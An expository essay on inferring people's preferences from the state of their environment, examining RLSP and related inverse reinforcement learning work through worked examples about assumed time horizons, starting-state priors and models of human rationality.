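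*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses prices to separate attention from preference. A household may stay with its electricity supplier unless something prompts it to look around. If it always compared every offer, a £100 rise in its own supplier's price would make it as likely to switch as a £100 cut by every rival, since only the difference in price would matter. But a household that isn't looking will notice the higher bill and miss the rivals' cuts, so a stronger response to the rise is a sign of inattention.

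In the simplest version of their model, a customer looks at all the offers with probability μ, which depends on the price p₀ of her current supplier, and otherwise stays put. Let s₀ be the share of customers who stay, and sⱼ the share who go to rival j, whose price is pⱼ. Then

∂ ln μ / ∂p₀ = (1 / sⱼ) · (∂sⱼ / ∂p₀ − ∂s₀ / ∂pⱼ)

When the current supplier's price, p₀, rises, some customers who were already comparing offers switch to the rival, and so do some who start comparing because of the rise. A change in the rival's price affects only those who were already comparing. For them, a £1 rise in p₀ has the same effect as a £1 cut in the rival's price, so subtracting the response to the rival's price from the response to p₀ leaves the effect of more customers starting to compare. Suppose the rival has 20% of customers. It gains another 0.6% of all customers if p₀ rises by £1, and loses 0.4%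 to the current supplier if its own price rises by £1. The difference of 0.2%, divided by 20%, is 1%, so each extra pound on the bill increases the proportion of customers who compare offers by about 1% of its current value.

This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would look around if the bill were high enough, or that attention follows a particular curve. They also assume that a one-pound price cut matters equally whichever offer it applies to, and that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved influences on taste. Inattention that doesn't respond to price produces no asymmetry, so the method can't detect it.

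The researchers tested a related version, in which each product has its own chance of being noticed, with 149 students at Yale. Each student made 50 choices from random selections of ten items from the university bookstore, with expensive items more likely to appear. The researchers then analysed the choices as if they didn't know which items had been on the screen. A standard model, which assumed that students saw all the items, estimated the effect of price on preference at −0.054. The estimate based on the items actually shown was −0.173. Students had often chosen expensive items because they saw them more often, which led the standard model to underestimate how much they disliked high prices. The new method gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted it.

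The test favored the method, because the researchers generated the selections with the same kind of rule the method assumes. The method was also imprecise about items that rarely appeared, as it should be, but it avoided the standard model's mistake of treating those items as unpopular.

Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less and get a less exact answer. They assume only that everyone considers at least a certain number of options, and leave open how people come to consider some and not others. If there are five options and a person considers at least three, she must prefer the one she picks to at least two others, so it is one of her three favourites. Many different preferences will usually fit such data, and the method returns all of them.

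Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to car insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that the customer pays. People who pay extra for a low deductible can seem extremely afraid of risk, and some earlier estimates of risk aversion were implausibly high. They found that mild risk aversion could explain the data if households differed in which deductibles they considered. More than three in four households must have considered only some of those available. For example, a household without savings might rule out a high deductible because it couldn't find the money after an accident. Its choice of a low deductible would then be evidence that it lacked savings, and an observer who ignored this would mistake the choice for fear of risk.

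Preferences can also affect which options people know about. Someone who loves coffee is more likely to have heard of the good shop across town, so not knowing about it is weak evidence of indifference to coffee. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's main method excludes most links of this kind, while Barseghyan and colleagues allow any. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) takes a middle course by letting people with different types of preference consider different options, while assuming that what they consider is otherwise unrelated to their tastes.

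An observer who sees only one bathroom has no price changes to compare, but she can still use the weaker argument. If there are four colours of tile and she is confident that the tenant considered at least two, then brown is not the tenant's least favourite. To say more, she needs evidence of what the tenant knew and could do. A tin of white tile paint under the sink would show that the tenant knew of an alternative and had bought the paint for it. If the tin is unopened, the observer should check whether the lease allows painting before concluding that the tenant changed her mind.

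## Assuming how long people have been acting

How long the tin has been under the sink also matters. If the tenant bought the paint yesterday, she has hardly had time to open it, but if she bought it three years ago, she has probably given up on painting. An observer who finds only the tin has to assume how much time has passed, and in RLSP this assumption is the past horizon, T. A larger T makes the same room better evidence of what people avoid and, usually, worse evidence of what they were trying to get done.

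### A vase and two apples

Suppose that the vase in the corridor survives any one day with probability 0.998 if people care about it and 0.90 if they don't. If the days are independent, the probability that it survives T days is the daily probability multiplied by itself T times, so

likelihood ratio = 0.998^T / 0.90^T ≈ 1.109^T

After one day the ratio is 1.1, so an observer who started at even odds is only 53% sure that people care. After ten days the two survival probabilities are 0.98 and 0.35, the figures used for the corridor at the beginning, and the ratio is 2.8. After 50 days the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.005, the ratio is about 176, and the observer is more than 99% sure.

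Now suppose that a basket started out empty and holds two apples. A keen picker adds an apple with probability 0.5 at each step, and an indifferent one with probability 0.05. For someone who picks with probability p, the probability of exactly two apples after T steps is

P(two apples) = [T(T − 1) / 2] · p² · (1 − p)^(T − 2)

The first factor counts the pairs of steps on which she could have picked the apples. It is the same for both people, so it cancels:

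likelihood ratio = (0.5 / 0.05)² · (0.5 / 0.95)^(T − 2) ≈ 100 · 0.526^(T − 2)

Each apple multiplies the ratio in favor of keenness by ten, and each step without an apple nearly halves it. If T is 5, three steps had no apple and the ratio is 14.6. If T is 20, eighteen steps had no apple and the ratio is about 0.001. The ratio drops below 1 between T = 9, where it is 1.1, and T = 10, where it is 0.6. So two observers who disagree only about whether Alice has had 5 steps or 20 will draw opposite conclusions from the same basket.

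Assuming a longer time has opposite effects in the two calculations because the observer is estimating how often something happens. Two apples in T steps is a rate of 2/T, which suggests someone keen if T is 5 and half-hearted if T is 20. No breakages in T days is a rate of zero however large T is, and a larger T only makes the observer surer of it.

A large T also makes small doubts matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vase stood behind glass the whole time. This lowers the ratio only from 2.81 to 2.76 after ten days, but from 176 to 60 after 50 days, and the ratio never exceeds 84 however long the vase stands. An observer who relies on the vase surviving for years therefore has to be much surer that nothing else protected it than one who relies on a week.

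The observer needs to know whether Alice could have kept picking apples. If the basket holds only two, a keen picker fills it and stops, and the ratio after 20 steps is 3.8 instead of 0.001. The same goes for someone who wanted two apples for lunch and then went indoors. RLSP could handle the small basket, since the basket's size is part of the dynamics. It would have trouble with the lunch case, because a fixed weight on apples in the basket makes the third apple worth as much as the first.

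### When RLSP assumes the wrong T

Shah and colleagues tested this in their gridworlds. They gave RLSP different values of T, let the robot act on the reward it inferred, and measured how much true reward the robot earned as a fraction of what the best behaviour would have earned. The robot always had the same number of steps, so only the assumption about Alice changed. They treated every starting state as equally likely, because with a single fixed start a wrong T often made the observed state impossible. (Nobody can fill an empty basket with two apples in one step.)

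The robot did worse when T was too small. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, many goals could explain them, even to a robot that knew exactly which actions she took. Someone two steps inside a kitchen may be on her way to the kettle, the fridge or the back door.

When the assumed time T was too large, RLSP still learned what not to do, as the vase calculation suggests. But it no longer succeeded at the apple task. If Alice has had 100 steps and collected only two apples, she can't have cared about them much, since she could have collected many more. The inferred weight on apples could even be negative if a person moving at random would have picked more than two in that time.

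The robot's performance also suffered in the battery room, but for a stranger reason. The train was running when the robot arrived, and in this room that meant the battery must have been put in two steps earlier. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have let the train stand still for most of them and then put the battery in at the 98th. She would have done this much sooner if she wanted the train to run, and would have had little reason to do it at all if she didn't care, so no reward function explains her behaviour well.

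Shah and colleagues conclude that T matters and must be set appropriately, but that performance "degrades gracefully" towards what the robot would achieve by following its instruction alone. On this view, a wrong T can make RLSP useless but not harmful. In most of these rooms, though, the instruction alone already fails, so a bad inference could do little further damage. Shah and colleagues also tuned the balance between the instruction and the inferred reward, which may have hidden some bad inferences.

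They warn that this robustness may be specific to gridworlds. People make long plans with smaller plans inside them, and a T that is too small covers only part of a long plan. Someone fitting a new kitchen starts by tearing out the old one. An observer who assumes she began this morning could conclude that she dislikes cupboards, and a robot acting on that conclusion might remove the rest of them, which would be much worse than doing nothing.

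### Treating the present as the end

RLSP also treats the observed state as the last one Alice cares about, an error that no value of T corrects. In Shah's example, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of boxes. It may infer that she likes having boxes there, when she only needs them for the move.

Suppose that packing takes 2 units of trouble and the new flat is worth 5 to Alice. With β = 1, someone who is indifferent to boxes packs with probability 0.95 if she takes the flat into account. An observer who assumes Alice's plan ends tonight leaves the flat out, so he expects such a person to pack with probability only 0.12. He expects someone who values a roomful of boxes at 5 to pack with probability 0.95, so he thinks packed boxes are about 8 times as likely if Alice loves boxes as if she is indifferent to them. If he counted the flat, they would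 be only about 1.05 times as likely.

Changing T can't fix this because T counts steps before the observation, and the missing steps come after it. Shah has said there was no good reason for the assumption. The researchers took it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where it makes more sense because a demonstration usually ends when the task is done. They noticed the mistake late and left it because the results were good enough. It mattered little in their rooms, where nothing was a step towards something later, but many real rooms contain signs of unfinished plans, such as a half-read book or a suitcase by the door.

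One solution is to model Alice as someone who will carry on indefinitely, though this may make her reward harder to identify. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) studies a standard control problem with quadratic costs and linear dynamics. With no end date, many different objectives can generally produce the same behaviour, unlike when the end is fixed. This is probably because someone with a deadline acts differently as it approaches, which gives extra evidence about what she wants, whereas someone without one follows the same rule throughout. An observer who sees only a single room never sees that change, so the observer may lose less by dropping the deadline.

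### Using T to train the algorithm

Lindner and Shah say that in Deep RLSP the value of T is "no longer critical". In the original algorithm, a wrong T forced Alice's history to be too hurried or too idle. Deep RLSP learns to simulate backwards by training on many sorts of recorded movement, not only on histories that begin in a particular kind of state and last exactly T steps. Its simulated pasts don't have to reach a particular state within T steps, so T is only the number of steps the algorithm looks back.

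This let Lindner and Shah increase T gradually during training, adding a step whenever the updates to the weights became small enough, or after ten updates at the latest. Making the backward and forward simulations agree is much easier over one step than over ten, and they found the gradual increase crucial to good performance.

The drawback is that Deep RLSP can't use knowledge of where people began. Lindner and Shah give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. Knowing whether she set out from New York or Tokyo would help show which flight she took. Without a known starting point, the algorithm could in principle infer a past in which nothing ever changed and Alice did nothing, although this did not happen in their experiments.

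Deep RLSP also lost the evidence that builds up over time. A vase that has stood in a busy corridor for fifty days is far better evidence of what people want than one that has stood there for a day, but an algorithm that looks back only ten steps treats both cases the same. Lindner and Shah suspect that the cheetah that learned to balance on its front leg sometimes fell over for a related reason, because their short simulated pasts didn't teach it to stay stable for longer than T. The choice of T may not be critical in principle, but in practice they could use only small values because errors build up in the inverse models.

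### How far ahead people plan

In RLSP, T is the number of steps Alice has had, and it also determines how far ahead she looks, since at every step she plans up to the moment of observation. In real life these can be very different; someone who has lived in a house for ten years may plan a week ahead. Recent research on unknown horizons in inverse reinforcement learning is mostly about how far ahead people plan.

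A common way to model how far ahead a person looks is with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step she has to wait for it. A low discount factor means that she cares mainly about the near future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an observer doesn't know the discount factor and assumes a wrong one, one common method finds either no reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour or exactly one (apart from an added constant), which may be false. If it finds none, the observer can tell that something is wrong, but if it finds a false one, the fit is perfect and she has no sign of the error. For instance, if Bob never thinks about tomorrow, an observer who assumes that he plans ahead might conclude from his empty fridge that he dislikes breakfast.

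The same paper finds that it helps to watch several people who want the same thing but differ in how far ahead they look. Some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. With more than two such people, only a small set of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour, so in many applications it should be possible to identify both the reward and the discount factors. The method relies on everyone wanting the same thing, which would be a risky assumption about flatmates.

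Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a planning horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results when data are scarce. They prove a two-part limit on how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the expert's. One part comes from estimating the reward from few examples. It grows with the assumed horizon, because a longer horizon allows more kinds of behaviour and makes it easier to fit accidents in the data. The other part comes from planning over too short a horizon, and shrinks as the assumed horizon approaches the true one. The best horizon is usually an intermediate one, which they find by cross-validation, learning from some of the data and testing on the rest.

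Pretending that a vase has stood for one day instead of fifty throws away nearly all the evidence it provides. Scarce data is therefore a poor reason to assume a short T, the time people have already had to act, even though a single observed state is about as little data as one can have. Cross-validation can't be used to choose T either, because there is no second state to test on.

People may plan further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled each decision as a mixture of planners who want the same thing but look different numbers of steps ahead, and let the mixture depend on the situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method that doesn't limit how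 far ahead people plan, their model's accuracy in predicting people's next action in new episodes rose from 55% to 65% on the road and from 63% to 72% on the highway. Measures based on the inferred depth of planning also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were, which suggests that the model picked up something real about them, rather than predicting better simply because a mixture of planners is more flexible.

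All these methods need records of what people did. They could improve the model of Alice that goes into RLSP, but an observer can't use them to work out how long ago she moved in.

### Choosing a value for T

The state usually gives a minimum for how long someone has been acting. A house of twenty cards took at least twenty placements, and two apples took at least two trips if Alice carries one at a time. It is hard to infer much more from the state alone. A keen picker has exactly two apples after 4 steps with probability 0.38, and an indifferent picker has exactly two after 40 steps with probability 0.28. The basket is therefore almost equally good evidence for a short period of keen picking and a long period of indifferent picking.

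The observer can do better with a record of movement. *Control Input Inference of Mobile Agents under Unknown Objective* (2023) uses the first part of a moving agent's path to estimate the total number of steps in its plan. It tries longer and longer durations, and the fit improves until the assumed duration reaches the true one.

An observer of a room can put limits on T by looking for something with a date on it. The vase's likelihood ratio rises with T, so she only needs a minimum. If a photograph shows the vase in its place ten days ago, the ratio is at least 2.8. The apples' ratio falls with T, so she needs a maximum. If last Tuesday's newspaper lines the bottom of the basket, nobody began filling it before Tuesday, and if that left time for no more than 5 steps, the ratio is at least 14.6.

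Logs and documents can also show how long people have been acting. A lease has a starting date, a receipt shows when somebody bought the vase, and a file system usually records when somebody last changed each file. Such dates can be misleading. Copying a folder, for example, can give old files new dates, which makes it look as if people have only just begun to arrange them.

Days are often the wrong unit for T, because what matters is how many chances people had to act. A vase that has stood in a holiday cottage for ten years may have had people walking past it for only two weeks a year, or 140 days in all. Nobody can pick apples from an orchard in March. The right T can also differ between objects in the same room. If Alice has lived there for a decade but bought the vase last week, T for the vase is one week, even if T for the bookshelves is ten years. RLSP uses a single T, so an observer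 would have to model the purchase or treat the vase separately.

If no date is available, the observer can spread her belief over several values of T instead of picking one:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(T) · p(s₀ | θ, T), summing over the possible values of T

She should average the probabilities of the state first and only then take the ratio. Suppose T is equally likely to be 5 or 20 in the apple example. The average probability of two apples is 0.156 for a keen picker and 0.105 for an indifferent one, a ratio of 1.5. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 7.3, which greatly overstates the evidence. For the vase, if 1, 10 and 50 days are equally likely, the correct ratio is 2.3, although the average of the three ratios is 60. The possibility that only a day has passed keeps the ratio low, because the vase would probably have survived a day whether or not anyone cared. (The starting state may be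 uncertain as well, and the observer can sum over that in the same way.)

The closest formal work on this is *Statistically Consistent Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Tracking with Random Time Horizon* (Zhang, Ringh and colleagues, 2022). It models someone who starts following a moving target at a random time, and tests the method on a person turning their elbow to track a signal. It proves that the estimate approaches the person's true objective as the number of recorded movements grows. The observer has to know the longest time the person could have been acting, and the person must sometimes act for that long. The method uses whole recorded movements, so it can average over many people's starting times, but the observer of a room has only one starting time, which she never saw. Asking a neighbour when Alice moved in may help her more than a better algorithm would.

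## Assuming what the world was like beforehand

The neighbour may also remember what the flat looked like on the day Alice moved in. The observer needs to know this because a room is evidence of effort only where it differs from how it started. An empty living room suggests that Alice likes bare rooms if the flat came furnished, but it is no evidence of her taste if the flat came empty and she arrived yesterday.

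People inherit many of the things around them, and an inherited object is usually weaker evidence of what they want than one they had to get for themselves. Suppose someone who likes having a painting in the hall hangs one within a year with probability 0.6, and someone who doesn't care does so with probability 0.05. If the wall was bare when Alice moved in a year ago, a painting there now is 12 times as likely if she likes having one. But if the last tenant left the painting behind, Alice only had to leave it alone. She might do that with probability 0.98 if she likes it and 0.80 if she doesn't care, so the painting is only about 1.2 times as likely to be there if she likes it.

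### Apples that may have been there already

The basket with two apples gave a likelihood ratio of 14.6 in favor of a keen picker when Alice had had five steps. That calculation took it for granted that the basket started out empty. Suppose the observer now thinks it equally likely that the basket already held two apples, in which case Alice has added none. She has to add up both possibilities for each kind of picker:

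P(two apples) = Σ P(start) · P(two apples | start), summing over the possible starting states

- Keen picker: ½ · 0.313 + ½ · 0.031 = 0.172
- Indifferent picker: ½ · 0.021 + ½ · 0.774 = 0.398

The ratio is 0.172 / 0.398 = 0.43. An observer who began with even odds was 94% sure that Alice was keen, and is now only 30% sure. The conclusion reverses because a keen picker would hardly ever do nothing for five steps, while an indifferent one usually would. If the basket could also have started with one apple, and all three starts are equally likely, the ratio is 0.50. Starts with three or more apples don't change the ratio, because nobody takes apples out of the basket in this example, so the count can't fall to two.

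Two apples in the basket are evidence of keenness only if the observer is at least 72% sure that the basket started empty. If she is 95% sure, the ratio is 5, about a third of its value when she is certain.

Not knowing where a person started matters less in some rooms than in others. In one room from the cookie-crumb experiments by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, an observer can tell from the crumbs that the person was heading for corner C, even though she could have come in by either of two doors. In another room, the crumbs show which door she used but leave two corners possible.

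The experiments assumed that all doors were equally likely to be used. That assumption would matter in a room where the crumbs lie equally on the path from the front door to A and the path from the back door to B. If the doors are equally likely, so are the two goals. But if nine in ten visitors use the front door, A is nine times as likely as B, entirely because of how often each door is used.

### A known start and a uniform prior

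Shah and colleagues ran RLSP in each of their gridworlds under two assumptions. In one, the algorithm knew the state in which Alice began. In the other, it had a *uniform prior* over starting states, which means that it treated every possible state of the room as an equally likely beginning. The inferred weights changed as follows:

| Room | Known start | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | Negative on broken vases, slightly positive on carpets | Less negative on broken vases, almost zero on carpets |
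| Toy train | Negative on broken vases and broken trains | Less negative on vases, slightly more negative on trains |
| Apples | Positive on apples in the basket | Less positive |
| Batteries | Negative on batteries | Slightly less negative; barely positive on the train losing charge |
| Far-away vase | Almost zero on broken vases | Negative enough for the robot to avoid the vase |

The weight on broken vases shrinks because many of the new pasts never take Alice near the vase, so its survival is weaker evidence that she was avoiding it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the weight on the train grows instead. Some of the new starting points are closer to the track than her actual one, and from there she would have had more chances to step on it.

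The change in the carpet weight is an improvement, because Alice often has no carpet to cross when she begins at one of the other starting points. On average across all the starting points, crossing carpets no longer helps to explain the state of the room, and the weight falls almost to zero.

In the apple room, RLSP made the same kind of correction as in the sum above, since Alice has picked fewer apples if one or two were already there. The weight fell but stayed positive, and the robot still harvested. It also still delivered the battery in both versions of the battery room. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is "quite robust" to the uniform prior, and that its designers need not be particularly careful in choosing a prior.

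The apple example shows that this conclusion is too general, because changing the starting prior turned good evidence for keenness into evidence against it. The gridworld result doesn't contradict this, because it mostly reflects the robot's behaviour. The robot's instruction in the apple room was blank, so nothing competed with the inferred reward, and a tiny positive weight on apples would have sent it to the trees just as a large one would. A robot that also had to sweep floors would have needed to know how much the apples mattered.

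In the battery room, the robot's good behaviour may have hidden a mistake in what RLSP inferred. With the uniform prior, RLSP considered pasts in which the train began with very little charge and Alice let it stop before she put the battery in, which is why it gave losing charge a slightly positive weight. In the hard version, where the instruction didn't mention the train, the robot probably fetched the battery mainly because it had inferred that Alice disliked batteries.

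The comparison also leaves out the most dangerous case, an observer who is sure of the wrong start. If the basket held two apples all along, the correct ratio is 0.04, strong evidence that Alice is indifferent. An observer who is certain that the basket started empty gets 14.6. The observer has no way to see the mistake, because an empty basket could easily have led to the current one. She would notice it only if she had assumed a start that could not have led there, such as five apples.

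Shah and colleagues are more cautious at the end of their paper. They suspect that too small a T would do the most harm when the prior over starting states contains little information. The observer who wrongly assumes that work on the new kitchen began this morning could still avoid a bad inference if she knew that half the old cupboards were already gone by then.

A prior can also be uniform over pasts without being uniform over starting states. Jeon and colleagues treat the observed state as a choice among possible states. They score each state by its average reward over every past that ends in it, giving each past equal weight. If Alice either picks an apple or doesn't at each of five steps and ends with two in her basket, ten of the possible pasts start with an empty basket, five start with one apple, and one starts with two. The empty start therefore gets 10/16 of the weight, or 63%,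 and the start with two apples gets 6%.

These shares are the same whatever Alice wants, whereas in RLSP they depend on what she wants. If the three starts are equally likely, an RLSP-style calculation puts the probability that the basket already held two apples at 6% if Alice is keen and 77% if she is indifferent. The version with equal pasts gives hardly any weight to the most plausible explanation for an indifferent Alice, that she found the apples there and left them. Jeon and colleagues note that their version is not equivalent to the original, though they found that it recovered a good deal of information in a small example with a rug.

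### The far-away vase

The uniform prior seems most useful in the last room in the table. Alice starts in the bottom left corner and walks to a black door. A vase stands well away from any sensible route between the two, but directly on the robot's way to the purple door. When RLSP is given Alice's starting position, it learns almost nothing about vases, and the robot walks straight through this one. Both methods that penalize change avoid the vase, since they protect things regardless of what Alice did.

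With a uniform prior, the robot goes round the vase, because it now considers pasts in which Alice started at the purple door. From there, the shortest way to the black door would have broken the vase. The vase is whole, so in those pasts she must have taken care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues call it counterintuitive that uncertainty improves the result here.

For a robot that really doesn't know where Alice started, the inference is sound but weak. Suppose that one start in ten would have taken her past the vase, and that it then survives with probability 0.98 if she cares and 0.35 if she doesn't, as in the corridor. From the other nine it always survives. The ratio is

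(0.9 + 0.1 · 0.98) / (0.9 + 0.1 · 0.35) = 0.998 / 0.935 ≈ 1.07

This raises even odds to 52%, which may still be enough to change the robot's route if going round takes only a step or two. But Alice did not start at the purple door, so the vase was never at risk and its survival has a ratio of 1. Anyone who learned that she started elsewhere would have to give up the inference.

The problem with relying on the prior here is that the robot would also protect a cobweb hanging across the same part of the room, reasoning that Alice might have come that way and must have ducked. It would be wrong about the cobweb on the same evidence it has for the vase, so that evidence can't be what makes it right about the vase.

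Lindner and Shah used the same room two years later, but describe it as a test of what an algorithm *cannot* learn. They count it as correct that Deep RLSP learned nothing significant about the vase. This interpretation fits the evidence better than the earlier one, but the robot still breaks vases.

### What people are assumed to want

The robot breaks the vase because of what it assumed about Alice's preferences before it looked at the room. RLSP's Gaussian prior on the weights is normally centred on zero, which makes Alice as likely to want vases broken as to want them whole. If the state adds no evidence, these possibilities cancel out and the robot treats the vase as if it weren't there. A prior centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1 would instead put the chance that she minds at 84%, and the robot would go round the vase wherever she had started.

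That prior could come from other people's houses, where an observer can learn that residents care about vases but not about cobwebs. Corrections and demonstrations can contribute too, since whatever a robot has learned from them becomes its prior when it enters the room. The risk is that the observer mistakes her prior for something she learned from the room. If she is 90% sure before she sees the far-away vase, she will be 91% sure afterwards, with nearly all of that confidence coming from her prior.

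Shah and colleagues tried one other centre for the Gaussian, the instruction itself. They point out that this seemingly principled way to combine what Alice asked for with what her room shows assumes that her own reward is probably close to the instruction. Most likely, though, she has given the instruction because she wants something *changed* in a room she has already arranged to suit her. In the rooms with the vase, the train and the batteries, this method gave very similar results to adding the two rewards, with some evidence that adding them was slightly more robust.

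The list of features is also a prior, and a stricter one, because leaving a feature out gives every preference about it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose Alice picks only ripe apples, and her basket holds two because only two were ripe. An observer whose features include the number of apples but not their ripeness cannot infer this. The observer may conclude that Alice only mildly wants apples, or have a robot fill the basket with unripe ones.

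Even the choice of units for a feature is an assumption about what Alice wants, though it doesn't look like one when someone writes it down. If the feature is the number of apples and its weight has a standard deviation of 1, a single apple could easily be worth 1 unit to Alice. If the feature is the number of dozens, the same prior gives the value of a single apple a standard deviation of 1/12, so the observer starts out nearly certain that one apple is worth very little to her.

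Shah has said that he isn't sure whether features are more like facts about the world or more like values. Deep RLSP learns them from data, but someone still has to choose the data. Lindner and Shah list random movement, recordings of people playing and curiosity-driven exploration as possible sources, and note that the source will determine how good the features are. A robot that learned its features by moving randomly around an empty room would be unlikely to learn one for vases.

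### A past in which nothing happened

Deep RLSP doesn't use a prior over starting states, because its backward models learn from varied movements. Lindner and Shah chose this training partly so that the training data would resemble the data the models are later used on, and partly so that the algorithm could work when the starting state is unknown.

The drawback is that the algorithm could settle on a past in which nothing ever changed, so that a basket with two apples had always held two. Simulating backwards from the observed state would then give the same state at every step, and so would simulating forwards. The two feature totals would be equal, the gradient would be zero, and the algorithm would stop as if it had found a solution.

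Lindner and Shah tested a remedy in case this happened. They compared the earliest state in each backward simulation with an example of a known starting state, using *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then gave more weight in the gradient to simulations that began in a more similar state.

The remedy made no difference in the gridworlds and no consistent difference in the physics simulator. The average score for running forwards rose from 6,078 to 7,657 with fifty observed states. The average for the hopper that loses points when it falls dropped from 2,998 to 1,544 with ten. The pendulum's average went from 303 to 6 with one state, from 335 to 667 with ten, and from 339 to 5 with fifty, probably only because a different handful of runs happened to succeed.

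These were poor tests of the idea. The observed states came from various points in long runs, and a simulation that goes back at most ten steps would seldom get near the beginning, so knowing the true start could correct little. The remedy also can't help when nothing happens in any of the simulated pasts. It changes how much each past counts, but if every past has a gradient of zero, their weighted sum is zero too.

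## Choosing a model of human rationality

An observer who knew exactly what Alice's flat looked like on the day she moved in, and how long ago that was, would still need to know how reliably she does what she wants. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β set to 1. Watching her cannot fully confirm either the formula or the number.

### A weak preference or a careless person

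Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee every morning and picks tea 70% of the time. The Boltzmann formula then gives

β · (r(tea) − r(coffee)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Her choices determine only this product, and very different people could produce it:

| β | Value of tea minus value of coffee | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | Hardly minds which she drinks, but chooses carefully |
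| 1 | 0.85 | Prefers tea and sometimes slips |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Loves tea, but often picks up the wrong tin |
| −1 | −0.85 | Prefers coffee, and usually picks the drink she likes less |

Watching her for another year would give a more exact figure than 70%, but it wouldn't help the observer choose a row. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same is true of long sequences of choices.

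If β is positive, she prefers tea, and that is enough for a robot that only has to choose which drink to make. The size of β matters once the robot has to weigh tea against something else. RLSP adds the inferred reward to an instruction, so a robot told to iron might stop to make tea if it puts the value of tea at 8.5, but would carry on ironing if it puts the value at 0.17. The size also matters when the robot makes drinks for more than one person. A flatmate who picks coffee 88% of the time may have a stronger preference, or may just be more awake in the mornings and make fewer mistakes.

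An observer can estimate β from a choice by assuming what the person wants. Suppose a shop sells the same jar of coffee at two prices, £1 apart, and the tea drinker takes the cheaper jar 88% of the time. If saving £1 is worth £1 to her, β is about 2 per pound, and her preference for tea is worth about 42p. This only works if the tea drinker is as careful when choosing a drink as when choosing a jar, and she may well compare prices in a shop but grab the nearest tin at six in the morning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with a similar problem in training language models on people's ratings. It lets β depend on the particular answers being rated, whereas earlier work varied it with the rater's expertise or the type of feedback.

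The 30% of mornings with coffee may not be mistakes. Economists use much the same formula, but as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, they assume that the person always picks the best option and that the observer sees only part of what the person sees. Perhaps she drinks coffee whenever she has slept badly. In that case, β measures the observer's ignorance rather than her carelessness. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) take a record in which an expert's actions look poor and find the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make those actions optimal. For example, a doctor's strange decision may make sense if she noticed something about the patient that nobody wrote down.

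People do sometimes choose what they would rather not, as in the last row of the table, though that row looks absurd for tea. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model with a positive β could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

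### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from knowing what someone would do in every possible situation, which is the person's policy. The observer would have to split the policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns what the person wants into actions. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 is one planner, and with β = −1 it is another. Any reward function and planner that together reproduce the policy fit all the evidence that behaviour can provide.

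For any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the same policy. An observer who allows every possible planner therefore can't rule out any reward function, however long she watches.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and most of their paper is about why this doesn't help. Suppose Alice picks apples and puts them in a basket. The sensible explanation is that she wants apples in the basket and plans fairly well, but each of these would also account for everything she does:

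- She wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does in each situation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants as few apples in the basket as possible, and her planner does the opposite of what a sensible one would do with any given wish.

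The explanations that Alice wants nothing, that she wants exactly what she does, and that she hates exactly what she does can each be written as the shortest description of her policy plus a line or two. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. These three odd explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

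Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because a full account of Alice would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account needs figures like these, as well as decisions about what counts as a bias, which even a complete record of behaviour leaves open. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and sometimes change their own minds.

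The reversed explanation is a problem even if this conjecture is false. It differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell whether someone wants apples or wants to get rid of them.

Suppose the observer of the vase in the corridor thinks that β is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If people care about the vase, it survives with probability 0.98 when β = 1 and 0.02 when β = −1. If they don't, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. Both pairs average 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the intact vase is no evidence of whether people care about it. If she gives β = −1 a probability of only 10%, the ratio is 2.3, not far below the original 2.8. The inference therefore depends on her believing that people mostly act for their own ends rather than against them, and she can't have learned this from the vase.

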